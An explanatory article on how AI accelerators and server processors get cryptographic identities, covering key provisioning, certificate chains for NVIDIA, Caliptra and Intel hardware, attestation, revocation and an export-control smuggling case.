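# Certificates for AI chip identities: who issues them, how they are revoked, and what happens on repair, resale and expiry

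## What is a chip's cryptographic identity, and what does a certificate prove?

An AI accelerator is a chip for the large matrix calculations that train and run neural networks. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), such as NVIDIA's H100, which sits in a server next to an ordinary processor and which many users rent from a cloud company. Many accelerators and server processors leave the factory with a secret key inside and a certificate in which the manufacturer declares that the key belongs to one of its genuine chips. Together the key and the certificate make up the chip's cryptographic identity. They let someone check over a network that real hardware is responding, without seeing the machine or trusting the data centre's operator.

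Cloud customers use this check to decide whether to send a machine confidential data. It also matters for export controls, because the United States requires a licence to send advanced accelerators to China, and a regulator who wants to know where a particular chip went must first be able to tell it from every other chip. In both cases the identity depends on people as well as hardware, because somebody has to sign the certificate, report whether it is still valid, and decide what happens to it when the chip breaks, changes owner or gets old.

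### Serial numbers and keys

The older way to identify a piece of hardware is its serial number, which the manufacturer prints on a label and often also stores where software can read it. Serial numbers work well for warranties and stocktaking, but they are public, and anyone who can read one can copy it elsewhere.

A recent smuggling case shows how little that takes. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) announced an indictment over servers that a company in Southeast Asia bought from a US manufacturer for about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that many of the servers went on to China, and that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors to count. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a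 hair dryer to remove serial number stickers and put them on the replicas and their boxes. That defendant has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (October 2026). A second, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges and faces trial on 2 November, and the third is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* (October 2026). Much of this is still alleged, but the method would work whoever used it, because an inspector who compares stickers with a list would find the numbers he expects.

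A key pair consists of a private key, which the holder keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a large random number $d$ and the public key is $Q = dG$, where $G$ is a fixed public point on a curve and $dG$ is the sum of $d$ copies of $G$. A computer can calculate $Q$ from $d$ in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to recover $d$ from $Q$ on an ordinary computer.

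The private key lets its holder make a signature, a value that depends on both the key and a message and that anybody with the public key can check. The Schnorr signature scheme shows most plainly how this can work without giving the key away. To sign a message $m$, the signer picks a fresh random number $k$ and computes $R = kG$. The signer then computes $e = H(R, Q, m)$, where $H$ is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number that looks random, and finally

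$$s = k + ed$$

with the arithmetic wrapping around at a fixed large number. The signature is the pair $(R, s)$. The checker recomputes $e$ and tests whether $sG = R + eQ$. For an honest signer this always holds, since $(k + ed)G = kG + e(dG)$. The checker has seen $s$ but is left with one equation and two unknowns, $k$ and $d$, so the private key stays private. A forger without $d$ would need to find an $s$ that fits a value of $e$ he cannot steer. ECDSA, a more widespread elliptic-curve scheme, uses a different equation on much the same ingredients.

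Each chip has its own device identity key, a long-lived private key of this kind. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) studied the H100 by intercepting traffic between its software and hardware and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. They report that NVIDIA burns the key into fuses on the chip during manufacture. Because much of the firmware is closed, they could only infer that a single internal security processor can read the key.

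### One challenge and response

An attestation is a report about a chip's identity and firmware which the chip signs and somebody else checks. The software or service that does the checking is the verifier. One round goes like this:

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable random number, a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip collects measurements of itself, which are hashes of its firmware and settings (an H100 report has 64 such records). It adds the nonce and signs the whole report.
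3. The verifier confirms that the nonce in the report is the one it sent, then checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The verifier checks the certificates that connect this public key to the manufacturer, and whether the manufacturer has withdrawn any of them.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the values that the manufacturer publishes for approved firmware.

Without the nonce, an operator could save one good report from a genuine GPU and replay it for years after selling the GPU. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the internet standards community's reference description of attestation. It notes that a matching nonce shows the chip signed the report after the verifier generated the nonce, but that the chip may have collected the measurements earlier, for instance at start-up.

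The H100 signs its reports with a separate attestation key, not with its identity key. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU derives the attestation key pair by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

Step 4 needs more explanation, because anyone can generate a key pair and answer challenges with it correctly. The verifier needs a reason to connect the key with a real GPU, and a certificate supplies one. A certificate is a signed statement that binds a name, and possibly other attributes, to a public key. The textbook *Understanding Public-Key Infrastructure* traces the idea to Loren Kohnfelder's 1978 bachelor's thesis. Device certificates today mostly follow the X.509 format, and *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008) sets out its rules for the internet. In a device identity certificate,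 the signer, usually the manufacturer, states that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip.

A certificate authority (CA) signs certificates. A root CA signs its own certificate, while an intermediate CA's certificate is signed by the CA above it. Intermediates let a manufacturer keep the root's private key locked away and rarely use it. The certificates from the chip's up to the root's form the certificate chain, which has five certificates on an H100. The verifier checks each certificate's signature with the public key in the certificate above it.

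The root certificate at the top of the chain is signed with its own key, so its signature doesn't prove that it is genuine. An attacker could build a chain from invented keys, including an invented root, and every signature would be valid. The verifier therefore needs its own copy of the genuine root, obtained separately. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's verifier discards the root certificate that the GPU's driver supplies with the rest of the chain and uses a local copy instead, in case someone has tampered with the driver.

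The verifier must also check whether the issuer has revoked any of the certificates, meaning it has published a statement that they should no longer be accepted. The issuer can publish a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed and dated list that verifiers download, or run a server that answers queries about one certificate at a time under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). For the H100, the verifier queries an NVIDIA server about each certificate. The H100 verifier also does steps 3 and 4 in reverse order, checking the chain first and requesting the report only if the chain passes. The order matters little because both steps have to succeed.

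A warehouse inspector with this tool would do better than one with a list of stickers, because a replica with no working GPU in it has no key and cannot sign anything. However, a replica with a small computer and a network link inside could pass the inspector's nonce to the real server in another country, which would sign it. The inspector would learn that the real chip exists and works, but he would have to rule out such a link to conclude that the chip is in the box in front of him.

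### Who does what when a customer rents a GPU

Suppose a hospital wants to run a model over patient records on rented GPUs without letting the cloud company read them. It would use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected mode in which the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter what the processor is working on. The hospital is the relying party, the one who acts on the verifier's result. For an NVIDIA GPU, the roles are roughly as follows.

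| Role | Who plays it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Device under test | The GPU | Holds the keys and signs the report |
| Certificate authority | NVIDIA | Signs the certificates, from the root down to the chip's identity |
| Supplier of reference values | NVIDIA | Publishes the measurements of approved firmware |
| Source of revocation status | NVIDIA | Runs the OCSP server |
| Verifier | Software on the hospital's rented machine, NVIDIA's cloud service, or another company's service | Checks the report, the chain and the measurements |
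| Relying party | The hospital, or a key server acting for it | Sends data, or releases decryption keys, if the result is good enough |
| Operator | The cloud company | Owns and runs the hardware |

The cloud company has no part in the checking. That is deliberate, since it is the party the hospital wants protection from.

NVIDIA's documentation for confidential containers (software packages that run inside a TEE) describes a broker that releases secrets only after a verifier has evaluated the evidence. Encrypted software images stay encrypted until then. The hospital could likewise store its records encrypted on the cloud company's disks, and the rented machine would receive the key only after its GPU passed verification.

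Gu and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's protected mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the main processor, which uses Intel's or AMD's technology. Intel, which offers its own verification service, warns that checking only the GPU is not a complete solution and recommends checking both together. Microsoft, Intel, and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for the combined result on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The hospital therefore relies on certificates from two manufacturers for one rental, and a weakness in either would undo the protection.

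Customers have some choice of verifier. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service checks the evidence and returns a signed token, which the customer can show to others. Birkholz and colleagues compare this arrangement to a passport, because the relying party needs to trust only the office that issued the document. They also describe a background-check arrangement, in which the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its choosing. Using NVIDIA's service reduces privacy, because the company collects IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. Customers who run the verifier locally avoid sending reports to the service, but on the H100 the local software still gets its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

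An operator can also sign its own certificate for a chip it has bought. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, has a draft specification for such owner certificates. Even then, the operator normally checks the manufacturer's certificate first, so it still relies on the manufacturer to identify the chip.

### What a valid certificate shows

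A certificate shows that the manufacturer, or someone in control of its signing key, vouched for this public key as belonging to a genuine chip, and that nobody has altered the statement since. A fresh signature also shows that something holding the matching private key answered just now. Everything else the verifier learns comes from the measurements in the attestation report or from outside the system.

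NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the company's GPU attestation results. Version 3.0 has fields for the nonce match, the report's signature, the expiry date and revocation status of the certificates, the hardware model, a unique device identifier, driver and firmware versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. It has no field for the country the chip is in, its owner's name, or an export licence.

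The manufacturer signs a chip's certificate before it sells the chip, so there is no buyer to name, and later sales or shipments don't change the certificate. An H100 that reached China illegally has the same key and certificate it had in the factory. Unless the manufacturer revokes that certificate, the chip will pass the same checks as lawfully sold chips from the same production line.

A manufacturer's certificate doesn't show who owns a device, which matters even when nobody has broken a law. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network. The certificate can show that a laptop is genuine and healthy, but a visitor's healthy laptop of the same make would also pass. The company needs its own record of the devices it owns and their keys.

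The most awkward gap is key theft, because everything above assumes that the private key exists only inside the chip. If an attacker extracts the key, or copies it in a factory that generated it outside the chip, software on any computer can produce signatures that pass the verifier's test, which checks only that the signer has the key. Revocation helps only after the manufacturer learns of the theft.

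A genuine chip can fail the check because a certificate has expired or because the verifier cannot reach a server, so a failure does not prove that the chip is counterfeit. NVIDIA's result distinguishes between expired, revoked and invalid certificates, and the revocation server can also return "unknown".

### The stages of an identity's life

- **Creation:** the chip acquires its secret, in the factory or by generating it internally.
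- **Signing:** the manufacturer's CA signs a certificate for the public key.
- **Use:** verifiers challenge the chip and check its chain.
- **Repair:** a workshop replaces parts, and the machine may come back with a different identity.
- **Resale:** a new owner takes over a chip whose factory key the old owner also relied on.
- **Expiry:** the certificate reaches its end date, whether or not the chip still works.
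- **Revocation:** the issuer withdraws the certificate, which can happen at any point after signing.

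## How does a chip get its key and its first certificate?

A chip's identity starts with a random number, the device secret, which should differ in every chip and stay inside it for life. The chip calculates its identity keys from this number. Anyone else who learned the number could calculate them too, so the keys' security depends heavily on who could have seen it in the factory.

Caliptra is an open design for a small security block that chip makers can build into their processors and accelerators, and its public documentation describes this stage. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contributed to the specification. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that maintains it, lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server chips among the products due to use Caliptra.

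### Injecting the secret or generating it on the chip

A factory can inject the secret, meaning a machine outside the chip generates it and the production line writes it into the chip's fuses. Alternatively, the chip can generate the secret with its own random number generator. Caliptra 2.0 supports both methods, each with a 512-bit starting value (the seed).

With injection, the seed exists outside the chip, at least briefly. A dishonest employee or an intruder in the factory's network could write the same seed into several chips, which would then all derive the same keys and fit the same certificate. If a manufacturer ordered 10,000 chips and the factory made 12,000, the extra 2,000 could share identities with chips from the order and pass the same checks. The manufacturer might notice only if two chips with the same identity turned up in the same verifier's records.

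Someone could also keep a copy of the seed and impersonate the chip with software. Caliptra makes this harder because the seed is encrypted in the fuses and can only be decrypted with a key built into the hardware of every chip in the same class, so a thief would need both the encrypted seed and the key. Someone could still clone the chip by copying the encrypted seed into another chip of the same class, which would decrypt it to the same secret.

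Generating a secret on the chip avoids exposing it. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experimental security chip that Microsoft and Graphcore put on a development board beside Graphcore's AI accelerator. The first time the security chip starts, its start-up code generates a random secret, stores it in flash memory and permanently blocks all other firmware from reading it, so even Graphcore never sees it.

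That guarantee depends on the code that runs when the chip first starts. If a factory replaced that code, the chip could use a secret the factory had chosen in advance instead of generating its own. Vaswani and colleagues accounted for this threat by assuming that attackers control every step after the chip design goes to manufacture, including firmware loading.

The practical advantage of injection is that a manufacturer that keeps a copy of each secret can work out a chip's future keys and certify them without contacting the chip, which Graphcore couldn't do. But anyone who stole the database of secrets could impersonate every chip in it.

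### Getting the first certificate signed

The chip now needs a certificate from the manufacturer. It asks for one with a certificate signing request, a message that contains its public key and that it signs with the matching private key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* recommends roughly this order of work:

1. The factory's test machine moves the chip into its manufacturing state. Fuses record the state, so the chip can move forward to later states but never back.
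2. The test machine starts the programming of the fuses, including the seed and the hashes of the keys that will authorise firmware.
3. The chip derives its device identity key and produces a signing request, together with an HMAC, a keyed hash that only a holder of the right secret key can calculate.
4. The test machine passes both to a hardware security module (HSM), a hardened computer that holds a CA's private key and signs with it without releasing it.
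5. The HSM checks the HMAC and signs the device identity certificate.
6. The test machine moves the chip into its production state, which closes most of the test access that the earlier steps needed.

The HMAC addresses a weakness in signing requests. The Open Compute Project points out in its draft on owner certificates that an ordinary request is signed only with the private key that matches the public key in it. The signature therefore shows that the sender has the private key, but not that the key is inside a chip. A dishonest operator could generate a key pair on a laptop, send the HSM a request for it in place of the chip's, and receive a genuine certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. The attack works just as well when chips generate their own secrets. CHIPS Alliance concedes that Caliptra 1.0 alone didn't prevent it. The HMAC in version 2.0 does, provided that nobody outside the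 chip and the HSM has the HMAC key.

Graphcore's design solves the same problem by putting a fresh secret into the start-up code of each batch of security chips. Graphcore derives a signing key pair from the secret and keeps only the public key. When the board maker collects the signing requests, the security chip must also sign a description of its start-up code that includes a new nonce. Graphcore checks this signature against the batch's public key before it issues any certificates. A security chip with substituted code would fail this check because its code wouldn't contain the secret. The certificate for the batch key is valid only until the batch's production date, which limits the use of a secret that leaks later. This was an example process for a future product, and the prototype board never went through it.

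Neither check would catch a factory that makes extra chips with the right design and code and a new secret in each, because those chips' certificate requests would be genuine. To detect them, the manufacturer would have to compare the number of certificates it signed with the number of chips it ordered and received, and account for the chips that failed testing. CHIPS Alliance leaves factory security outside its specification.

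### Deriving keys in layers

If a chip's firmware could use the device identity key directly, malicious firmware could sign a false report about itself. The usual remedy is to give each firmware version its own key. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security standards, calls its method the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE).

Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines the calculation. When the chip resets, DICE hashes the first piece of code that will run after it, $F$, and combines the hash with the device secret $S$:

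$$C = \mathrm{HMAC}(S, H(F))$$

It then blocks access to $S$ until the next reset, erases any traces of $S$ from memory, and passes $C$ to the code. Nobody can feasibly compute $S$ from $C$. If malware replaces $F$, its hash is different, so it receives a different $C$, and it can't calculate the old one without access to $S$. The standard also allows a plain hash of the two values joined together, but says that HMAC protects $S$ better.

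The same step can be repeated, with $C$ in place of $S$ and the next piece of firmware in place of $F$. Caliptra has four layers of keys:

| Key | What the chip derives it from | What signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | The device secret | The manufacturer's CA |
| Local identity key | The same secret, plus fuses that an owner may program | The device identity key |
| First-firmware key | All of the above, plus the hash of the first firmware, the debug settings and the owner's firmware-signing key | The local identity key |
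| Runtime key | All of the above, plus the hash of the main firmware | The first-firmware key |

The runtime key signs certificates for keys that other parts of the chip can use for attestation. Only Caliptra's ROM, its unchangeable start-up code, ever uses the device identity key. Building the whole chain takes less than 200 milliseconds.

The layer below each piece of firmware writes the certificate for that firmware's key and includes the firmware's hash in it. If an attacker got malicious first firmware to run, that firmware could sign a certificate with a false hash for the main firmware. But the ROM would already have put the malicious firmware's own hash in the certificate below, so a verifier that checks the whole chain would find that hash and reject the chip. The debug settings serve a similar purpose, since a chip with debugging access unlocked derives different keys from a locked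 one.

The Trusted Computing Group warns that no key derived from the device secret can be stronger than the secret itself, so a long signing key would not make up for a short secret.

### A firmware update, worked through

A toy calculation shows which keys a firmware update changes. Instead of using HMAC, it multiplies the two inputs and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. It uses 345 as the device secret and leaves out the owner's fuses.

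The chip combines the secret with a fixed label, 2, to get the identity value, 690. The first firmware's hash is 25, and 690 × 25 = 17,250, which leaves a remainder of 301. The main firmware's hash is 40, and 301 × 40 = 12,040, which leaves a remainder of 76. The chip uses 690 to make its device identity key and 76 to make its attestation key.

The manufacturer then releases new main firmware with a hash of 73. At the next start, the chip calculates 690 and 301 as before, but the last step is now 301 × 73 = 21,973, which leaves a remainder of 39. Later, the manufacturer also releases new first firmware, with a hash of 58.

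| | As shipped | New main firmware | New first firmware as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity value | 690 | 690 | 690 |
| First-firmware value | 301 | 301 | 140 |
| Attestation value | 76 | 39 | 250 |

Anyone who learned the 76 could work back to 345 with school arithmetic, so real chips use HMAC with numbers hundreds of bits long.

After either update, the chip has an attestation key that no verifier has seen before. The manufacturer doesn't need to certify it. The chip's lower layers sign new certificates as the chip starts, and the verifier follows them down to the device identity key, whose factory certificate is still valid. The verifier then checks the new hashes against the approved values.

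NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 network adapter works this way. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*, the factory writes the fourth certificate in the adapter's chain into write-protected memory, and the three above it come with the adapter's software image. The adapter generates the fifth and sixth at every start and keeps them only while it is running. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the runtime firmware. BlueField-3, a processor that NVIDIA makes for network and storage work, has the same structure. However, NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* explains that the chip follows an older Trusted Computing Group draft, so it stores the firmware hashes under an identifier that the group's registry reserves for a different kind of data, and a verifier has to allow for this. The rules are still changing. A draft of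 version 1.2 of Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026) went out for public review in July.

If someone reinstalls the old firmware, the old keys come back. In the toy example the attestation value would return to 76, and any certificate for the old key would work again. The Open Compute Project therefore distinguishes this "deactivation" of a certificate from revocation. If a manufacturer finds a security hole in old firmware, the change of key won't keep that firmware out of use. The manufacturer has to remove the old firmware from its list of approved values or stop chips from loading it. Caliptra can block loading with a minimum version number stored in fuses.

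In Graphcore's prototype, the card identity key depends only on the device secret and never changes. The factory also certifies a second key, the platform identity key, which depends on updatable firmware, so an update makes that second certificate useless. The card identity key then acts as a CA inside the card and signs a certificate for the new platform key, while a separate certificate records the approved firmware's hash. This saves Graphcore from having to collect a new signing request from every card in customers' data centres and check that each came from a real card.

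However, the updatable firmware handles the card identity key. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that malicious firmware could certify a platform key under another version's hash. Their main defence is that the card runs only firmware signed by Graphcore. They also describe a stronger variant in which only the unchangeable start-up code can access the card identity key, much as with Caliptra's ROM, but they left it out of the prototype to keep that code simple.

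Another limit of the prototype is that its security chip is a separate microcontroller on the board, so the certified identity belongs to that chip and not to the accelerator. An attacker with access to the board could tamper with the connection between them. Vaswani and colleagues propose fixing this by building the security chip into the accelerator in later generations.

### Certificate authorities at the factories

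A manufacturer keeps its root key locked away, but its production line has to keep running when it loses its connection to headquarters. CHIPS Alliance recommends putting the HSM that signs chip certificates on an isolated network, which in practice means keeping a signing key at or near the factory. A manufacturer can do this without moving its root key by giving the site its own intermediate CA, linked to the root by one or more certificates.

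NVIDIA documents such an arrangement for its switch trays, the units in a rack that connect the GPUs to one another. Each tray contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that keeps keys and signs attestation reports. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) gives four levels:

- **Root:** NVIDIA's identity root CA.
- **Headquarters intermediate:** a CA for TPM identities, which NVIDIA keeps at its headquarters.
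- **Facility intermediates:** CAs that certify the individual devices, with multiple instances for each manufacturing facility.
- **Device:** the TPM's attestation key.

The TPM has another key that can only decrypt, and its certificate comes from the company that made the TPM. NVIDIA lists the key's purpose as proving ownership of the TPM. A checker could encrypt a random number to this key and see whether the device returns it, which would give some evidence about the TPM that doesn't come from NVIDIA's factories. The tray's other security chips, which NVIDIA calls external roots of trust, don't provide this kind of independent evidence. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) describes DICE chains that lead only to an NVIDIA root.

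Having several facility intermediates also limits the damage if one of their signing keys is stolen. The thief could certify any number of fake devices, so NVIDIA would have to revoke that intermediate, and every genuine device it had certified would then fail verification too. If four intermediates had each certified the same number of trays, revoking one would affect a quarter of the trays rather than all of them, as it would with a single shared intermediate.

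NVIDIA publishes the root and intermediate certificates for the switch trays of its newer Vera Rubin racks, with their fingerprints, so that verifiers can check they have the right ones. *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists a root, one second-level intermediate and four third-level intermediates, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. It doesn't explain the gaps in the numbering or match the numbers to factories, so an outsider who found a fake certificate could see which intermediate had signed it but would need NVIDIA's help to learn which site to investigate. The root is called "NVIDIA Platform Identity CA", a different name from the one in the TPM documentation, so it isn't certain that the two pages describe the same chain.

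### From the key to the serial number

To act on a chip's certificate, an export official or a warranty department has to know which key goes with which serial number.

Caliptra's certificates contain two kinds of serial number. The chip calculates the certificate's own serial number by hashing the public key, so the number always matches the key. The manufacturer's serial number for the device is a 128-bit value that the factory writes into fuses, and Caliptra copies it into the certificates it generates. Caliptra doesn't use this number to calculate the keys, so if the factory fuses the wrong one, every signature still verifies and the certificates contain the wrong number.

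The number on the label is tied to the key even less directly, since it depends on the printer and the factory's database. Servers also have their own labels, and matching a server's number to the keys inside it requires the server maker's record of which accelerators it installed.

Suppose a factory swaps the records of two accelerators, A and B. Both are genuine, so both pass attestation and neither customer notices the swap. Then A goes missing, and the manufacturer looks up its serial number and revokes the certificate listed there, which is B's. The verifier now rejects B, a working chip, while A continues to pass.

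An engineer who has the chip can easily find the mistake by challenging the chip, reading its public key and comparing it with the label. If the chip has disappeared, the manufacturer has only its factory logs. It can correct a database entry afterwards, but it can't rewrite a wrong number in the chip's fuses, so it would have to keep a list of exceptions for as long as anyone relied on the chip's certificate.

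## Who signs the identities of today's GPUs and server processors?

The companies that design the main chips in an AI server also sign their identities. NVIDIA signs for its GPUs, Intel and AMD sign for their processors, and each company has its own root CA. The certificate chains differ mainly in what the last certificate identifies. On an H100, it identifies a single GPU. On an Intel server, it can identify a group of processors that share an identity. One kind of AMD certificate identifies only the cloud company that runs the processor.

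### The five certificates of an H100

From the chip upwards, the H100's certificate chain looks like this, according to Gu and colleagues:

| Certificate | Whose key it contains | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU's attestation key | The GPU, with its device identity key | The GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU's device identity key | NVIDIA's provisioner CA | The GPU |
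| Provisioner | The provisioner CA | NVIDIA's model CA | The driver |
| Model | The model CA | NVIDIA's root CA | The driver |
| Root | The root CA | Itself | The driver, but the verifier uses its own copy |

The GPU supplies the two certificates that are specific to it. Many GPUs can share the other three, which is probably why NVIDIA distributes them with the driver instead of storing them on every chip. Judging by its name, the provisioner CA seems to do the same job as the factory intermediates in NVIDIA's TPM chain.

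Part of the evidence about the GPU therefore comes from software that an attacker may have altered. This does little harm in the case of the provisioner and model certificates. If an attacker changes the driver to supply a model certificate for his own key, the verifier rejects it because NVIDIA's root never signed it. At worst he makes a genuine GPU fail the check, and someone who controls the driver could stop the GPU from working anyway.

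The verifier replaces only the root certificate with a local copy, because an attacker who could substitute their own root could forge the whole chain.

The customer then has to trust the local copy, which comes with NVIDIA's verifier software. A cautious customer can compare it with the copy on NVIDIA's Device Identity Services site, which NVIDIA describes as "a PKI for NVIDIA devices". A PKI, or public-key infrastructure, is the set of CAs and services that issue certificates and report their status. The site's menu listed the device root certificate, two levels of intermediates and the documentation for the revocation service (NVIDIA, 2023). Comparing the copies would reveal a verifier that somebody had tampered with on its way to the customer, but not a mistake or a break-in at NVIDIA, because both copies come from there.

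### The chain that signs the approved measurements

NVIDIA publishes its approved firmware hashes in signed files called reference integrity manifests, which it generates when it builds its drivers and firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service that hosts them.

Each GPU needs two of these files. One covers the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the GPU's board. The other covers the driver, because the driver package contains some of the GPU's own firmware and loads it into the GPU at start-up. Gu and colleagues describe how the verifier uses the files:

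1. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the GPU's signed report.
2. It downloads the matching files from NVIDIA.
3. It checks the certificate chain inside each file, after adding its own copy of the root.
4. It checks the file's signature with the last certificate in that chain.
5. It compares each measurement in the report with the values that the files allow.

NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* includes a sample XML file for a driver for Blackwell, the GPU generation after the H100's. The file contains a numbered list of SHA-384 hashes, a signature and four certificates. Each entry in the list has a field for the number of alternative values, so NVIDIA can approve more than one hash for the same measurement.

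These certificates belong to a different chain from the GPU's. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the revocation service includes a sample response involving an intermediate called "NVIDIA Reference Value L3 GH100 002" (GH100 is the chip inside the H100). The two chains can expire at very different times. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for two Blackwell GPUs, the identity chain is valid until the end of 9999, while the chain for the driver file expires in December 2027 and the one for the VBIOS file in October 2027.

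Separate chains make sense because NVIDIA signs a chip's identity once, during manufacture, but must sign new reference values with every driver release. If both jobs used the same intermediate, the people who release drivers would need access to a key that can certify GPUs.

A stolen provisioner key would also be more useful to a thief than a stolen key for signing reference files. With a provisioner key, he could certify a fake GPU that reports the hashes NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware. With the key that signs reference files, he could approve any firmware he liked, but he would still have to get it running on a real GPU, which accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

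NVIDIA's network devices use yet another chain. Their reference values come in a newer format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is standardising. NVIDIA's *COSE Validation* describes three levels: a CoRIM root, an intermediate for each product, and a signer for the files.

IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* (April 2025) examines one such file for a ConnectX-7 network adapter, then the only product to use the format. The file contains one configuration value and four hashes. Unlike the GPU files, it doesn't contain its certificate chain, only a link to the signer's certificate and a hash of it. The document suggests that including the whole chain would be more practical.

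The verifier also can't trust the link alone, because a forger could link to his own certificate and sign the file with his own key. As with the GPU's chain, it has to trace the signer's certificate up to its own copy of the root certificate.

In April 2025, anyone could download these files with a plain web request. The requests in NVIDIA's guide now include a key from a developer account. NVIDIA's terms allow people without a commercial licence to use the attestation services only to develop a confidential computing service. They need the licence before they charge for one.

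A customer who uses another company's verifier still depends on NVIDIA's signatures. Intel's verification service checks the processor but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, then includes NVIDIA's signed result in its own signed token. If NVIDIA's service doesn't respond, Intel returns no token. Intel also offers an option that checks the GPU's evidence locally, but it needs the same data from NVIDIA as NVIDIA's local verifier does.

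### One server, many identities

The GPU is only one of the parts that can sign for itself. A rack of NVIDIA's GB200 systems also contains switch trays, and NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* (updated in March 2026) lists the parts of a tray that have an identity key. There are six:

- the baseboard management controller, a small computer for administering the tray remotely
- an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the manufacturer can reconfigure
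- the tray's ordinary processor
- two NVSwitch chips, which carry the traffic between GPUs
- a TPM, which measures the operating system's bootloaders and some start-up settings

Apart from the TPM, each of these relies on an external root of trust, a separate security chip that holds the key and measures the component's firmware. The name on the identity is slightly misleading because the component itself does not sign. For example, a verifier checking the NVSwitch's identity checks a signature from a neighboring security chip that has hashed the contents of the switch's two flash memories.

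An operator who wants to check the whole tray needs six signed reports. The management controller collects five of them from the external roots of trust and passes them on. It could withhold a report but couldn't forge one, because it doesn't have the other chips' keys. The TPM's report isn't available through the management controller, so the operator must request it from the switch's operating system over a separate network port.

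NVIDIA lets an administrator request measurements through the switch's operating system without supplying a nonce, in which case the tray's management controller generates one. An operator who suspects that someone has tampered with the tray should supply the nonce himself, because otherwise he can't rule out that the report is an old one.

The company that makes a part doesn't have to be the one that certifies it. On H100 boards with an external root of trust, that root of trust is a Microchip controller, the CEC1736, according to Gu and colleagues. Both the controller and start-up code inside the GPU check the GPU's earliest firmware. The switch tray's TPM is another case, since NVIDIA and the TPM's maker each certify one of its keys.

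Only some NVIDIA parts let anyone else add a certificate. The network adapters and external roots of trust use a standard protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), which lets a device hold several certificate chains in numbered slots. NVIDIA puts its own chain in slot 0. Customers can put chains in the other available slots of the ConnectX-9 adapter. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* describes the same option for the ConnectX-8, and NVIDIA also documents it for the BlueField-3 processor. A cloud company could, for example, use a spare slot to mark an adapter as its own.

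NVIDIA states that it doesn't support attestation certificates from any other issuer on the external roots of trust. An operator that wanted its own certificate on every part of a rack could put one on the network adapters but not on the security chips in the switch trays. For those chips, the operator would have to keep a list of the NVIDIA-certified keys that belong to it.

NVIDIA also has several roots. Device Identity Services publishes one for devices and another for CoRIM files, in addition to the Platform Identity root for the Vera Rubin switch trays. A verifier for a whole rack needs the right root for each part and should use each root only for its own purpose. If it accepted any NVIDIA root for any check, a certificate meant for signing firmware values might pass as part of a chip's identity chain.

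The hospital from the earlier example would check only the processor and GPU that handle its patient records, and the protected mode encrypts the data that passes between them. The other identities matter more to the cloud company, which wants to know whether someone has replaced the firmware in its switches or management controllers.

### Intel's chain

Intel's server processors can protect part of a program with Software Guard Extensions (SGX) or a whole virtual machine with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Both rely on the certificates that Intel (2020) specified for SGX.

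The key at the bottom is the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). The chain above it has three levels:

- **Root:** Intel's SGX Root CA.
- **Intermediate:** either the Platform CA, for machines with more than one processor package, or the Processor CA, for machines with just one.
- **Leaf:** the PCK certificate.

The choice of intermediate CA determines what the certificate identifies. In a two-processor server, a common arrangement for AI work, the PCK belongs to the pair. Intel calls this a platform instance, and the pair's certificate includes a 16-byte identifier for it that single-processor certificates don't have.

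A small Intel program that runs in protected memory, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, uses the PCK to sign a statement that an attestation key was created on genuine hardware. That attestation key, rather than the PCK, then signs the attestation reports. The H100 does something similar when it signs a certificate for its attestation key.

Unlike the H100's identity key, the PCK depends on the security version of the processor's hardware and firmware. Each PCK certificate lists 16 component version numbers, plus one for the enclave. Suppose an update that fixes a security hole raises one of a server's components from version 5 to version 6. The server now has a different PCK and needs a different certificate from Intel that lists the new version. The certificate's 16-byte provisioning identifier doesn't change, so a verifier can still tell that both certificates belong to the same machine.

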